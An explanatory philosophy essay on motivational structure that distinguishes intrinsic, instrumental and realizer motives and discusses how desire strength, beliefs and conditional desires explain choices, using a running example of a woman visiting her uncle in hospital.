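# Motivational structure: intrinsic, instrumental and realizer motives, and which of them explain a choice

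## Motives, beliefs and the explanation of choices

An agent's motivational structure consists of the things the agent wants for their own sake, the things the agent wants because of those, and the beliefs that connect the two. An agent is someone who acts, and a motive (or "desire", in the same broad sense) is a state of wanting that can move an agent to act. Philosophers of action study motives to find out what makes behaviour intentional. Moral psychologists study them because people judge one another by their motives as well as their actions. Both face the difficulty that people usually have several motives for what they do, and only some of those motives explain the choice.

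### Ana's visit

Ana's uncle is in hospital, recovering from a hip operation, and she has promised to visit him on Saturday afternoon. She cares about his comfort. The ward is noisy and he sleeps badly, but an hour or two of company makes his day easier. She also values keeping her word, and would feel the same about a promise to someone she liked much less. Finally, she knows that she stands to inherit from him, and believes that a missed visit would upset him, perhaps enough for him to change his will. On Saturday she gives up a free afternoon she had been looking forward to and sits by his bed until supper.

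Suppose Ana went on a visit she had promised. She wants some things for themselves (intrinsic motives), some as a means to something else (instrumental motives), and some as instances of something she values (realizer motives). Her desire to catch the bus was instrumental, and it explains why she was at the stop. Her desire to make the visit was a realizer motive, because the visit was an instance of keeping her word. She also wanted a free afternoon, which explains why she hesitated but not why she went, because it counted against going.

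Her uncle's comfort, her promise and the inheritance remain as possible motives for Ana's visit. Any one of them would make sense of it, so three neighbours who each knew about a different motive could give three explanations that each sounded complete. Listing what Ana wants would not show which motives moved her, because she wants all three things but may not have acted on all of them.

### Desire and belief

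The usual starting point is a simple model in which an action requires both a desire and a belief. Ana might want to comfort her uncle but stay at home because she thinks he will be sedated all day. She might also stay at home despite believing that a visit would comfort him, if she does not care whether he is comforted. The philosopher Donald Davidson, who gave this model its modern form in 1963, called the desire and belief together a "primary reason". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that he can get one there. This is a rationalising explanation, which shows what made the act worth doing from the agent's point of view. Davidson added that the desire and belief must also cause the act.

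Philosophers call the model "Humean", after David Hume, who wrote that reason is the slave of the passions. Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, states it exactly: action requires a desire, and it requires no mental states besides a desire and a means-end belief. To predict what someone will do, one also needs quantities, and Sinhababu (2011), in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, supplies them. Each desire contributes a force for or against an option. The force is the strength of the desire multiplied by the difference that, in the agent's view, the option would make to the probability of satisfying it. The agent takes the option with the highest total:

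total force for an option = sum over all desires of (strength × believed change in probability)

In this version, Ana's desires have arbitrary strengths of 10 for her uncle's comfort, 6 for keeping her word, 20 for the inheritance and 8 for the free afternoon. She thinks that visiting him rather than staying at home would raise his chance of a comfortable day by 0.5 and her chance of inheriting by 0.05. Visiting would also keep her word, which staying at home would break, but it would rule out the free afternoon. The total is 5 + 6 + 1 − 8 = 4, so she goes. The inheritance is what she wants most, but it contributes least to the total because she thinks one visit hardly affects her chance of getting it. The arithmetic doesn't settle whether the inheritance was a motive she acted on or only one she had.

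Few philosophers now think that desire and belief are enough to explain action. Michael Bratman pointed out that desires do not settle what a person will do. Someone can want clean teeth and know that this takes a dentist, but not go until they form an intention to go. In what David Velleman named the "standard story" of action, desire and belief cause an intention, which causes the person's movements. Ana formed her intention on Tuesday, and when a friend suggested the cinema for Saturday, she did not weigh everything up again. Adding intentions makes the model more realistic, but it does not help to choose between the neighbours' explanations, because Ana's intention is to visit her uncle whichever desire produced it.

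### Normative and motivating reasons

We answer "Why did she go?" by giving a reason, but the word "reason" has more than one use. A normative reason counts in favour of an act. A motivating reason is a reason for which someone acts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for the Chancellor to introduce it. This may also be the Chancellor's motivating reason, but a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Similarly, her uncle's loneliness and her promise are both normative reasons for Ana to visit the hospital, but she could go for neither of them.

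Sometimes the reason that moves an agent is false. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity moves him, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Similarly, suppose Ana's uncle left everything to a charity years ago and never told her. Protecting her inheritance may still be why she goes, even though it gives her no reason to go.

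For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers took a motivating reason to be a state of the agent's mind, such as a desire paired with a belief. Only a minority now hold this view. Jonathan Dancy objected that people must be able to act for good reasons, and that a good reason is a fact favouring the act, such as the fact that a man is lonely. A mental state is not a fact of that sort. *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* (2008) contains a related argument. If a woman sells her car because it will save her money, that is her reason both for selling it and for wanting to sell it. Saying only that she wanted to sell it leaves out what she saw in selling.

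Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, accepts part of this. When Ana deliberates, her uncle's loneliness is in the foreground and her own desires are in the background, but the loneliness moves her only because of what she wants and believes. Smith adds that these background states are also needed to explain the actions of agents who do not deliberate at all. This seems right as far as it goes. A visitor to the next bed knows just as well that Ana's uncle is lonely, but walks past him. To explain why the same fact moves Ana and not the visitor, we have to mention what each of them cares about. We can therefore call Ana's desire for her uncle to be comfortable her motive, and the fact that he is lonely and would be glad of company her motivating reason.

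The Humean model needs "want" only in a weak sense, in which most people want to go to the dentist. A friend who objects that Ana did not want to go at all, but went because she had promised, is using "want" in a strong sense linked with pleasure and preference.

### Standing and occurrent desires

Ana wants her uncle to be comfortable even while she is answering emails and not thinking about him. Philosophers call a desire *standing* when it is currently playing no part in the agent's mind, and *occurrent* when it is playing some part. Some hold that only occurrent desires are real and that a standing desire is just a tendency to produce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives an example that counts against this view. Nora notices a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen and is delighted. The natural explanation is that she already wanted to try new teas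 when she saw the tin.

An occurrent desire need not control what the agent does. Someone can get up and make breakfast while thinking longingly of bed. The agent may also be unaware of the desire. A person who wants a new inkstand might, without noticing the wish, move clumsily and break the old one. So Ana might think of the will on the bus without going for the money, and the money might have something to do with her trip even if the will never crosses her mind.

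### What a desire is

None of this explains what a desire is. The main theories each treat one or more of desire's effects as essential to it, but they disagree about which. Each also suggests its own account of what makes one desire stronger than another.

| Theory | To desire something is | A stronger desire involves |
|---|---|---|
| Action-based | to have a disposition to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about | a disposition to act on it rather than on a rival desire, other things equal |
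| Pleasure-based | to have a disposition to feel pleasure when it seems to be so, and displeasure when it seems not to be | more pleasure or displeasure |
| Good-based | to believe it good, or for it to appear good | a greater appearance of goodness |
| Learning-based | to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning | more such learning |
| Cluster | to have enough of these features and others like them | some average of them |

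The action-based theory of desire is the most widely held. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, list it as the field's main dogma and name the view that desires are positive evaluations as its chief rival. Pineda-Oliva, in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, argues that it is correct. Critics object that it counts too many states as desires. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player whose belief that a certain serve will produce a double fault makes him so nervous that he serves that way. He is disposed to serve that way but does not want the double fault. The theory may also exclude some desires, since a person can apparently wish never to have been born, and no action could bring that about.

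The other theories also face objections. Pleasure looks more like a result of getting what one wants than like the wanting itself. Rats want to get away from cats, though it is doubtful that anything appears good to a rat. Smith points to perverse people, who may be moved by features that they think count against an act. The learning-based theory draws on neuroscience. Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* treats intrinsic desires as brain states that commonly cause impulses to act, feelings and shifts of attention, but need not cause any of them. This implies that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires if it could learn in the right way, which many readers find hard to accept. Cluster theorists avoid the extreme cases by making no single feature essential, but their condition that "enough" of the features be present is vague.

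### Strength and pull

The choice between these theories matters most when a desire's effects vary but the desire itself apparently does not. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who wants a child, Cecilia, to do well is more ready to help her when cheerful than when low, when wide awake than when sleepy, and when the benefit comes today rather than next month. It would be odd to conclude that the person cares less about Cecilia when sleepy. Yet if a desire's strength just is readiness to act, or the amount of pleasure, it should vary with these conditions. On a learning-based or cluster theory, it can stay constant.

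Sinhababu similarly distinguishes the *dispositional strength* of a desire, which is a lasting baseline, from its *motivational force* at a given moment. Vivid perception or imagination increases the force without changing the baseline. A smoker who is trying to quit wants to stop more than he wants to smoke, even while he is asleep. In a smoky room, the smell adds force to the weaker desire until he lights up. The distinction explains both this lapse and why he avoids smoky rooms, knowing how they affect him.

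Sinhababu developed the distinction to answer Christine Korsgaard, who had argued that Humeans make irrational action impossible, because if what people want most is whatever they do, nobody can fail to pursue what they want most. Korsgaard's example is Howard, a man in his thirties who must have a course of injections now if he is to live past fifty. He agrees that a long life is the greater good but refuses because injections horrify him. On Sinhababu's account, the needle is closer and more vivid to Howard than old age, so his aversion has more force on the day even though his desire for a long life is stronger.

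A defender of the action-based theory could adopt the same distinction and identify strength with the baseline disposition. They would then have to specify the circumstances in which behaviour reflects that disposition without distortion, and Sinhababu concedes that this is hard to do well. Still, ordinary judgements about people depend on some such distinction. If Ana had been exhausted on Saturday and stayed in bed, her uncle would have been wrong to infer from that alone that she cared little for him.

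### The psychologists' "intrinsic motivation"

Philosophers call a motive intrinsic when the agent wants something at least partly for its own sake. Psychologists use the word more narrowly. In self-determination theory, which Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) call one of the most widely studied theories of human motivation, intrinsic motivation means doing an activity because it is interesting or enjoyable. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, describe the standard laboratory measure. Participants work on a task, with or without a reward. The experimenter then tells them they need not continue and leaves them alone with the task and some distractions. The more time they spend on the task during this period, the more intrinsically motivated they are taken to be.

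Ryan and Deci class all other motivation as extrinsic, including much that a philosopher would not expect. Their category runs from acting under threat of punishment, through acting to avoid guilt, to acting on values that a person has examined and made fully their own. They count even this last kind as extrinsic because the person acts for an outcome separate from the activity. In *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, Ryan and Deci (2020) distinguish it from intrinsic motivation by contrasting value with interest. People acting on such values find the activity worthwhile, "even if not enjoyable".

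Ana's motive for keeping her promise can be intrinsic in one sense and not the other. Suppose she finds the ward dreary and the conversation hard going, and visits because she gave her word, which she values keeping for its own sake. A philosopher counts that motive as intrinsic, but Ryan and Deci count it as extrinsic because she acts from a sense of value and not from enjoyment. It fits their earlier definition of extrinsic motivation awkwardly, since keeping her word is not a separate outcome that the visit produces. If her uncle were good company that afternoon, she might also be intrinsically motivated in the psychologists' sense. Ryan and Deci allow for such mixtures, and hold that most intentional behaviour has more than one motive.

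## Wanting something for itself and wanting it as a means

Philosophers call a motive intrinsic when the agent wants something at least partly for its own sake, and instrumental when the agent wants something because they believe it will help bring about something else they want. Ana wants to catch the one o'clock bus because no other bus reaches the hospital during visiting hours. She wants to arrive during visiting hours because her uncle has an easier day when he has company. If someone asked why she wants him to have an easier day, she might have nothing to add, except that he is her uncle and she is fond of him.

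The words "at least partly" matter because people often want the same thing both for itself and as a means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a father wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, but he also knows that he would sleep badly if the child were in trouble. His desire is both intrinsic and instrumental. Ana is in the same position if she thinks that her uncle is less likely to change his will if he is comfortable. The fact that she gains from his comfort doesn't show that she wants it only as a means.

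When philosophers call a desire "instrumental" without qualification, they usually mean *merely* instrumental, meaning that the person wants the thing as a means and not at all for its own sake. Ana's desire to catch the bus is like this. If a friend offered her a lift, she would give up the bus without regret, and if the hospital sent her uncle home that morning, she would have no reason to catch it. The father, by contrast, would still want his child to do well even if a pill guaranteed him a good night's sleep.

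Desires about one's own desires can also be merely instrumental. Someone woken by a drunken reveller may want to yell at him, but also want not to act on that desire. Harry Frankfurt thought that the capacity for such second-order desires makes us persons. But the person woken may have this one only because they want to avoid having rocks thrown at the window.

### Causes, instances and signs

Lerner (2018), in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Motivation*, gives a more exact definition. A person's desire that P is instrumental, in his terminology, if the person has it only because

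A person wants P for the sake of something else, Q, when they desire Q and believe that P raises the probability of Q by causing, realizing or signifying it.

A desire is "final" unless someone has it only because of something else they want. Lerner's examples of desires that are not final come from three people who want to do the right thing. One wants to avoid punishment, and doing right would help bring that about. Another wants to do what his mother would approve of, and doing right would be a way of doing that. A third hopes he is predestined for salvation and thinks that good conduct would be a sign of it.

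"Derived" is a better word than "instrumental" for all of these, since only the person avoiding punishment wants to do right as a means in the ordinary sense. Ana wants a second pillow for her uncle because it would help him sleep, so her desire for the pillow is instrumental. She wants to visit him because visiting would be keeping her word, so that desire is a realizer motive. She also hopes to find his lunch plate empty, because that would be a sign that his appetite is back. Scraping the food into the bin herself would empty the plate but give her no better evidence about his appetite. Wanting a sign does not ordinarily give someone a motive to fake it, although a nervous believer might behave well to reassure himself that he is saved.

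Because of the word "only" in the definition, the father's desire for his child's welfare counts as final even though he also wants to sleep. Lerner takes "because" to refer to the person's rationale, meaning what they want the thing *for*. Ana may care about her uncle because he looked after her when she was small. That explains how she came to care about him, but she does not want him to be comfortable as a means to having had a happy childhood.

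### The strength of a derived motive

How much someone wants a means depends on how much they want the end and how useful they think the means would be. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, measures this with the same rule as before, multiplying the strength of the desire for the end by the rise in the probability of satisfying it.

Ana's desire for her uncle's comfort has a strength of 10. She thinks a visit would raise his chance of a comfortable day from 0.3 to 0.8, so the desire favours visiting with a force of 5. If she thought a phone call would raise the chance only to 0.5, the desire would favour calling with a force of 2.

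The force depends on how much the act raises the probability, not on how high the probability ends up. If her uncle had a 0.8 chance of a comfortable day whether or not she visited, the force would be zero however much she loved him. A basketball player who shoots from behind the halfway line just before time runs out knows that he will probably miss, but he has no chance of scoring if he keeps the ball, so his desire to score still favours shooting.

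The same calculation works for a means to a means. Suppose Ana cannot visit without taking the bus, and has a 0.9 chance of arriving in time if she takes it. If the bus affects her uncle only by getting her there, then taking it gives him a (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.75 chance of a comfortable day. This is a rise of 0.45, so the force in favour of taking the bus is 4.5, which is 0.9 times the force in favour of the visit.

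### Counting the same motive twice

Adding these numbers together would be a mistake. Without Ana's promise and the inheritance, her only motives are her uncle's comfort, with a force of 5 for going, and her free afternoon, with a force of 8 against, so she stays at home. If we added another 5 because she also wants to make the visit, the total in favour would be 10, and we would wrongly predict that she goes. Adding 4.5 for the bus would make the error worse. Each extra step would add to her motivation, so she would be more motivated to visit a hospital three bus rides away than one across the road.

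Ana wants the visit only because she wants her uncle to be comfortable, so the 5 points for the visit are the same 5 points as those for his comfort. Sinhababu makes this claim about instrumental desires generally, and suggests that the force of such a desire may just be the force of the final desire or desires behind it. Points can be added when they come from different desires, as when someone drinks whiskey both for the taste and to get drunk. The 6 points from Ana's promise therefore count toward the total for the visit, since they do not come from her concern for her uncle's comfort.

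The philosopher Richard Chappell makes a similar point about getting what we want. In *theorizing about desire* (2008), he imagines a prisoner who wants a hacksaw in order to escape. If we counted the hacksaw as a separate thing he wanted, we would have to accept two implausible claims. The first is that he would get part of what he wanted if he got the hacksaw but found it useless and stayed in prison. The second is that he would miss out on something if he escaped without it.

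Chappell concludes that only non-instrumental desires are philosophically interesting. That is reasonable if we want to know how well someone's life is going, but it goes too far if we want to explain what someone does. Ana's desire to catch the bus explains why she is running down the street. We can include it in the explanation, provided we don't count it as extra motivation on top of the desire it serves.

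### Where "what for?" stops

A merely instrumental motive has only the strength it gets from the end it serves. This is the basis of an argument, going back to Aristotle, that people must want some things for their own sake. Ana wants to catch the bus for the sake of the visit, and wants the visit for the sake of her uncle's comfort. If she wanted his comfort only for the sake of some further thing, and that only for the sake of another, and so on through everything she wants, none of her desires would have any strength of its own to pass on. But she is running for the bus, so she must want something at least partly for its own sake.

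The two ways to resist this argument are to let the chain run for ever or to let it turn back on itself. It isn't enough to reply that human minds are finite, since a person may have indefinitely many standing desires without thinking about them. The strength rule gives a better test. If every desire in a chain is merely instrumental, each must be as strong as the next one along multiplied by the rise in probability that connects them:

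s₁ = p₁ × s₂, s₂ = p₂ × s₃, and so on.

Suppose that Ana's desire to catch the bus has a strength of 4.5, and that each link in an endless chain of desires has a probability of 0.9. The desires behind it must then have strengths of 5, 5.6, 6.2 and so on, reaching about 870 after fifty steps and rising without limit. She would therefore have to want sufficiently remote things in the chain more than anyone has ever wanted anything. If every link were certain, the strengths could all be equal, but the chain would not determine whether they were all 5, 500 or zero.

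Instrumental desires can also form a circle. Imagine a man who wants to be fit only so that he can work long hours, and wants to work long hours only so that he can pay for the gym. The strength of his desire to be fit is then p₁ × p₂ times itself, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each means leads to its end. If either link is at all uncertain, that strength must be zero, and he will neither exercise nor work. People do act on circles like this one, presumably because they also want something in the circle for itself, such as feeling healthy.

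The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* distinguishes regresses that reveal some other fault in a theory from regresses that are themselves the objection. An endless chain of motives, each wanted only as a means to the next, is of the first kind. Its fault is that nothing in it accounts for the strength of its motives; its length alone would be harmless.

Every chain ends somewhere, but they need not all end in the same place. Psychological hedonists, who believe that pleasure is the only thing anyone wants intrinsically, therefore need a separate argument for that view. The fact that a person wants something for itself also doesn't imply that it is worth wanting. Tanner (2007), in *Intrinsic Value and the Argument from Regress*, considers the parallel argument that instrumental value requires intrinsic value. She takes it to show that we cannot think about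 moral value without the idea of intrinsic value, but does not claim that it proves that intrinsic value exists.

It can also be hard to say where a chain ends. A reader of Chappell's post objected that the prisoner probably wants to escape only in order to see his wife and children, and wants to see them only in order to live a good and meaningful life. Chappell replied that "a good and meaningful life" is an empty phrase until one says what it consists of, and that for many people it consists partly of time with their family. He could imagine being glad on his deathbed that he had at least had that time, even if everything else had gone wrong.

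Consolation is a useful but rough test of whether someone wanted something for itself. Suppose Ana's uncle has a good afternoon and then cuts her out of his will anyway. If she can honestly say "at least he had a nice day", she wanted his comfort at least partly for itself.

### How wanting an end moves someone to the means

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel asked how wanting one thing can move a person to do another. His example is a thirsty person who puts a coin into a vending machine. Thirst alone does not make anyone do that, because the person also has to understand money and vending machines. Nagel thought we still need to explain how this knowledge combines with thirst to produce the action.

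David Hume held that reason supplies no motivation here. Sinhababu's *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (2008) reports his view that "the impulse arises not from reason, but is only directed by it." On this view, thirst provides the impulse, and the belief about the machine directs it toward the slot. Finlay's *Motivation to the Means* describes several simple ways this could happen. Perhaps the desire and the belief together move us to act simply because human minds work that way. They may instead produce a new desire to insert the coin. Or perhaps everyone has a permanent extra desire to take the means to whatever they want.

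Nagel and Christine Korsgaard both objected that all such answers make the connection an accident of human psychology. Korsgaard pointed out that we can imagine a being who works out the means to her ends and is not moved by the result. We can also imagine creatures driven by thirst to do things they know will leave them thirsty. "They are built that way" would explain their behaviour as well as it explains ours, but only ours makes sense. Nagel and Korsgaard inferred that a rational person takes the means partly because she recognises that there is reason to. If reason has to help move someone even to buy a drink, it might also move people to be prudent or moral whatever they happen to desire.

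Finlay replies that desiring an end involves having some motivation towards it, and he takes his opponents to agree. A father may want his children to be happy, for example. Their being happy is not an action, so he cannot be motivated to perform it. Nor is his desire a desire to make them happy himself, since it would be satisfied just as well if they became happy without his help. According to Finlay, the father's motivation can only be towards making it the case that they are happy. But to believe that something is a means to their happiness is to believe that it would help make this the case. So anyone who desires an end is already motivated towards whatever they believe to be a means to it, and reason is not needed to supply that motivation. Nagel's coin example seems puzzling because of how he describes the action, which the thirsty person herself would describe as getting a drink.

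A person can have a motivation without acting on it. Finlay's example is Jason, who desires his brother's wife but never shows it. When someone offers Jason a job abroad, he finds himself counting the separation from her as a reason to refuse, and is immediately ashamed of the thought. Finlay holds that desiring consists of mental activity like this, even when it leads to nothing else.

This is a strong argument against someone who shares Finlay's view of desire, but Finlay accepts that it fails if desire can exist without motivation. The learning-based theory of desire allows this, and he says little against the theory beyond doubting that it could be right. His view also makes Korsgaard's unmoved being impossible. Consider a depressed man who says he wants to see his friends, knows that a phone call would arrange it, and feels no inclination to call. Finlay would have to say that something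 is blocking an inclination the man does have, or that he does not want to see them at that moment. Either might be true, but the man could sincerely deny both.

Korsgaard's side may do better to talk about intentions than about desires. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, notes that we are not required to take the means to something we merely desire. I might want a drink and reasonably decide to keep my coins. It is more plausible that I am irrational if I *intend* to get a drink and won't do what I know is necessary. Finlay doubts even this. In *Against All Reason?*, he argues that a rational requirement to take the means would have to be one that we could reasonably expect people to follow and that they could also break, and that no version meets both conditions. Korsgaard, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that there can be a requirement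 to take the means only if there are also norms for which ends to adopt.

Nagel also questioned whether a chain of motives must start with a desire. He granted that if I do something because I believe it will make me happy later, then I want to be happy later. But he thought this follows trivially from the description of what I did, so the desire need not have helped to cause it. In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden traces the passage's influence on Philippa Foot, John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy, and argues that it does not support the conclusions they drew from it. The problem is that what follows trivially from a description can still be a cause. If a man has sunburn, it follows trivially that he has been in the sun, but the sun still caused the burn.

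Even if Nagel were right, Ana could have intrinsic motives. Her belief that her uncle was lonely might have made her want to comfort him without any earlier desire, but she would still not want to comfort him as a means to anything else.

### Conditional desires

Some desires seem to depend on a condition without being desires for a means. Someone may want an ice cream later if he still feels like one. If he stops feeling like one and doesn't have it, it seems wrong to say that his desire was frustrated. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argued in 2008 that such a desire has both an object, the ice cream, and a condition, that he still feels like it. If the condition fails, the desire is cancelled, like a bet that is called off, rather than satisfied or frustrated.

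A conditional desire can be intrinsic, although it is easy to confuse with an instrumental one. Someone who wants ice cream only if they go on feeling like it does not want it in order to go on feeling like it. In *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), Chappell separates several ways a desire can involve an expectation about its object. The example used here is Ana, who plans to read aloud to her uncle and expects him to enjoy it.

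| Type of desire | What Ana wants | If she reads and he is bored |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | for him to enjoy himself, with reading as the means | the reading was no use |
| Conjunctive | to read to him and for him to enjoy it | her desire is thwarted |
| Conditional | to read to him, provided he enjoys it | her desire is cancelled |
| Contingent | to read to him for its own sake, though she would stop wanting to if he didn't enjoy it | she got what she wanted, but may not want it again |

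If Ana's desire to read to him is merely instrumental, a radio that he enjoyed just as much would do equally well. In the other cases, the radio is no substitute, because what she wants is to read to him.

Some desires that seem conditional may not be. In *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), Chappell discusses someone who wants tea only if there is sugar. This person probably wants tea with sugar, and is disappointed if there is none. McDaniel and Bradley had suggested that an ordinary desire for Bob to be happy is conditional on his happiness not having terrible consequences, such as a billion deaths. Chappell objected that he would still want Bob to be happy, but would want to prevent the deaths much more. Bradley replied that outweighing did seem the better account of that case. The distinction between a conditional desire and an outweighed one matters for Ana, who still wants her free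 afternoon when she gives it up, and may well resent losing it.

A conditional desire also differs from a preference about what should happen if the condition holds. Ana would prefer to be at her uncle's bedside if he were dying, but it would be odd to say that she now has any desire to be at his deathbed. Bradley suggested that a desire is "warmer" than a preference, with a pull more like an urge. He admitted that this is vague, but it gives some reason not to count every such preference as a motive.

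Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, doubts that we need cancellation to deal with these cases. In his example, Tom wants to eat, loses his appetite, and then eats anyway to avoid offending his host. McDaniel and Bradley say it would be wrong to call his earlier desire satisfied. Shaw replies that "satisfied" can mean that what Tom wanted came true, which it did. It can also mean that his desire ended in the normal way, through eating, which it did not, because he had already lost it. Once we separate these meanings, the puzzle disappears, though Shaw allows that there may be other grounds for accepting McDaniel and Bradley's theory. Either way, Tom's hunger is a different motive from the politeness that makes him eat.

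### When a means becomes an end

Suppose that Ana's cousin also visits the uncle, and began only because he hoped to be in the will. He later learns that everything will go to a charity, but he keeps visiting. He now thinks that visiting makes no difference to his chance of getting the money, so on the strength rule his desire for it should no longer move him to visit at all, and he must have some other motive.

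He may have come to want the visits for themselves. Or he may have enjoyed the old man's stories all along without noticing how much they mattered to him, or he may now be visiting to look good in front of the family. He could even be going out of habit, without having properly taken in the news. His turning up in April doesn't show that a means has become an end, because it doesn't rule out these other explanations.

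Still, such changes do seem possible. In *Structures of Dynamic Desire*, Chappell describes someone who likes ice cream but gets a headache every time he eats it, and eventually stops liking it. He learns to avoid the headaches but still dislikes the idea of ice cream. At first he avoided it as a means of avoiding pain, but now he is averse to it in itself. The headaches caused his aversion without being part of what he is averse to.

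Chappell compares this change to conditioning, and it does not look like reasoning. It is therefore compatible with the strict Humean view that Sinhababu defends, on which reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. The cousin may have become attached to the visits by spending enough Saturdays on the ward, without concluding that they were worth making for themselves. In that case, the will explains how he came to want the visits, but he no longer makes them for the money.

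## Wanting something as an instance of what one values

Ana wants to keep her word, and she has promised to spend this Saturday afternoon with her uncle in the hospital. Spending the afternoon with him is keeping her promise, so nothing else has to happen afterward for the promise to be kept. Catching the bus, by contrast, is a means of getting to the hospital.

Timothy Schroeder, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the term "realizer desire" for a desire for something that would count as one way of realizing what the person wants intrinsically. In his example of the drunken reveller, the person woken by the noise may keep quiet for fear of having rocks thrown, but may also want to be civil and tolerant for its own sake. Keeping quiet is itself civil behaviour, rather than a means of producing civil behaviour later.

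In the introduction to *In Praise of Desire*, Arpaly and Schroeder list realizer desires alongside intrinsic and instrumental ones. The same relation appears in their discussion of Huckleberry Finn, who protects Jim, a runaway slave, from slave-catchers. On their reading, Huck wants people to treat everybody with respect, which here requires saving Jim.

On Schroeder's account, a rational person who values keeping her word and concludes, perhaps unconsciously, that a visit would keep it will automatically come to want the visit. Philosophers who doubt that desires are parts of a mechanism can make the more modest claim that if we are right to credit Ana with valuing her word and believing that the visit would keep it, we should also credit her with wanting the visit for that reason.

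### Schmidtz's runner

David Schmidtz had already drawn the distinction in other words in *Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz 2008), first published in 1994. He imagines waking up and wanting to run two miles. If he wants to run just to be out running, the run is a final end. If he wants to run for the sake of his health, it is an instrumental end. If he wants some aerobic exercise, he calls the run a constitutive end, because running two miles is itself exercise rather than a means to it.

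Schmidtz points out that someone who wants exercise still has to choose a particular way of getting it. He could run or use his stationary bicycle. To decide, he might ask which is easier on his knees, which takes less time, and whether the bicycle would wake the neighbours. A realizer motive can therefore leave part of a choice unexplained. Ana promised to visit her uncle, so her promise explains why she visits. If she had only promised to "do something nice" for him, we would need other motives to explain why she visited instead of sending a cake.

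He also distinguishes ways of achieving an end from parts of it. Putting on a suit can be a way of being well dressed, but putting on a tie is only part of putting on a suit. If Ana had promised to visit on three Saturdays, the first visit would be only part of keeping her promise.

Schmidtz himself adds another kind of end, which he calls maieutic, from the Greek for midwifery. Kate is a teenager who wants to settle on a career but has no idea which. She chooses surgery and comes to pursue it for its own sake. Schmidtz argues that her reasons for choosing an end need not be her reasons for pursuing it, so she need not want to be a surgeon only as an instance of having a career. By the time she is at medical school, she has already settled on a career and is no longer trying to do so. Her motive to become a surgeon remains after her teenage wish has gone, whereas someone who wants to run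 as an instance of exercise loses that motive when they stop wanting exercise.

Some people pursue their careers just to keep busy, and Schmidtz accepts that for them the career remains a constitutive end. Which description fits Kate depends on her psychology, as it did for Ana's cousin, who kept visiting after he knew he would get no money from it.

### Telling instances from means

We can tell a realizer motive from an instrumental one by asking three questions about the act and the end it serves. Ana's visit serves two ends, comforting her uncle and keeping her promise, and the answers differ between them.

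| Question | The visit and her uncle's comfort | The visit and her promise |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a causal gap between the act and the end? | Yes. She may visit and find him in too much pain to enjoy it. | No. If this is the visit she promised, making it keeps the promise. |
| Could the end come about by another route, with the act dropped? | Yes. A quieter ward might do it. | No. If she stays at home, she breaks this promise. |
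| What is the linking belief about? | What makes his day easier | What she promised, and what counts as doing it |

A means must help cause its end, however short the delay between them. Pressing a switch is a means to having light, even though the light comes on almost at once. A delay also doesn't always show that an action is a means. If Ana has promised to visit on three Saturdays, she has not yet kept her word after the first visit, but all that remains is two more visits, which the first need not cause.

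To tell whether an act is an instance of what someone values or only a means to it, we have to look at what could replace the act. Whatever replaces the run must itself be exercise. A sleeping pill might give Ana's uncle a comfortable day, but taking a pill is not itself a comfortable day. Whether the person has an alternative is an unreliable guide. The runner could have cycled instead, even though the run is an instance of exercise, and Ana has no alternative to the one o'clock bus, even though the bus is only a means.

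The question about belief is the most useful, because people's motives depend on how they see things. Ana would check whether company does her uncle good by watching how he is when people visit, but she would check whether a visit would keep her promise by trying to remember what she said. If she had promised to come on Sunday but went on Saturday, nothing that happened on Saturday could make that visit the promised one. She would still have gone from a realizer motive, because she believed she was keeping her word.

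Doubts of this kind weaken a motive in the same way as doubts about whether a means will work. Ana's desire to keep her word has a strength of 6, so if she is only 70 per cent sure that she promised to go on Saturday, that desire gives her a motive of strength 4.2 to go that day.

The same act can be a means to one end and an instance of another, as the table shows. It can even be both in relation to the same value. If Ana keeps her word this Saturday, she may find it easier to do so next time, so the visit is an instance of keeping promises and may also be a means to keeping more of them.

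### Eating for pleasure

The case of someone who eats cake for pleasure is harder, because whether the eating is a means to pleasure or an instance of it depends on what pleasure is. If pleasure is a feeling that good food causes, then eating the cake is a means to it, and a pill that caused the same feeling would do just as well. This follows from Carolyn Morillo's theory, which identifies episodes of pleasure with the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system. Eating may cause that release, but it is a different event. Schroeder thinks the reward system is only one cause of pleasure, and cites evidence that rats without a working reward system can still enjoy tastes. On his view, too, the pleasure is an effect of the eating.

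But perhaps enjoying a cake is just eating it in a certain way, with relish and attention, and no separate feeling need follow. Eating the cake this way would be an instance of pleasure, as the run is an instance of exercise. A pill could not supply this pleasure, because the pleasure would consist in eating the cake. Eating a ripe pear might be a different instance of pleasure. Both accounts could be right about different pleasures. The glow after a large meal seems to be an effect of eating it, but enjoying a taste is hard to separate from tasting it.

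Few people have a theory of pleasure in mind when they sit down to eat, so we may have to ask what they would accept instead. Someone who would happily swap the cake for the pill wanted the cake as a means. If they refused the pill, we would learn less, since they might also want the cake for itself.

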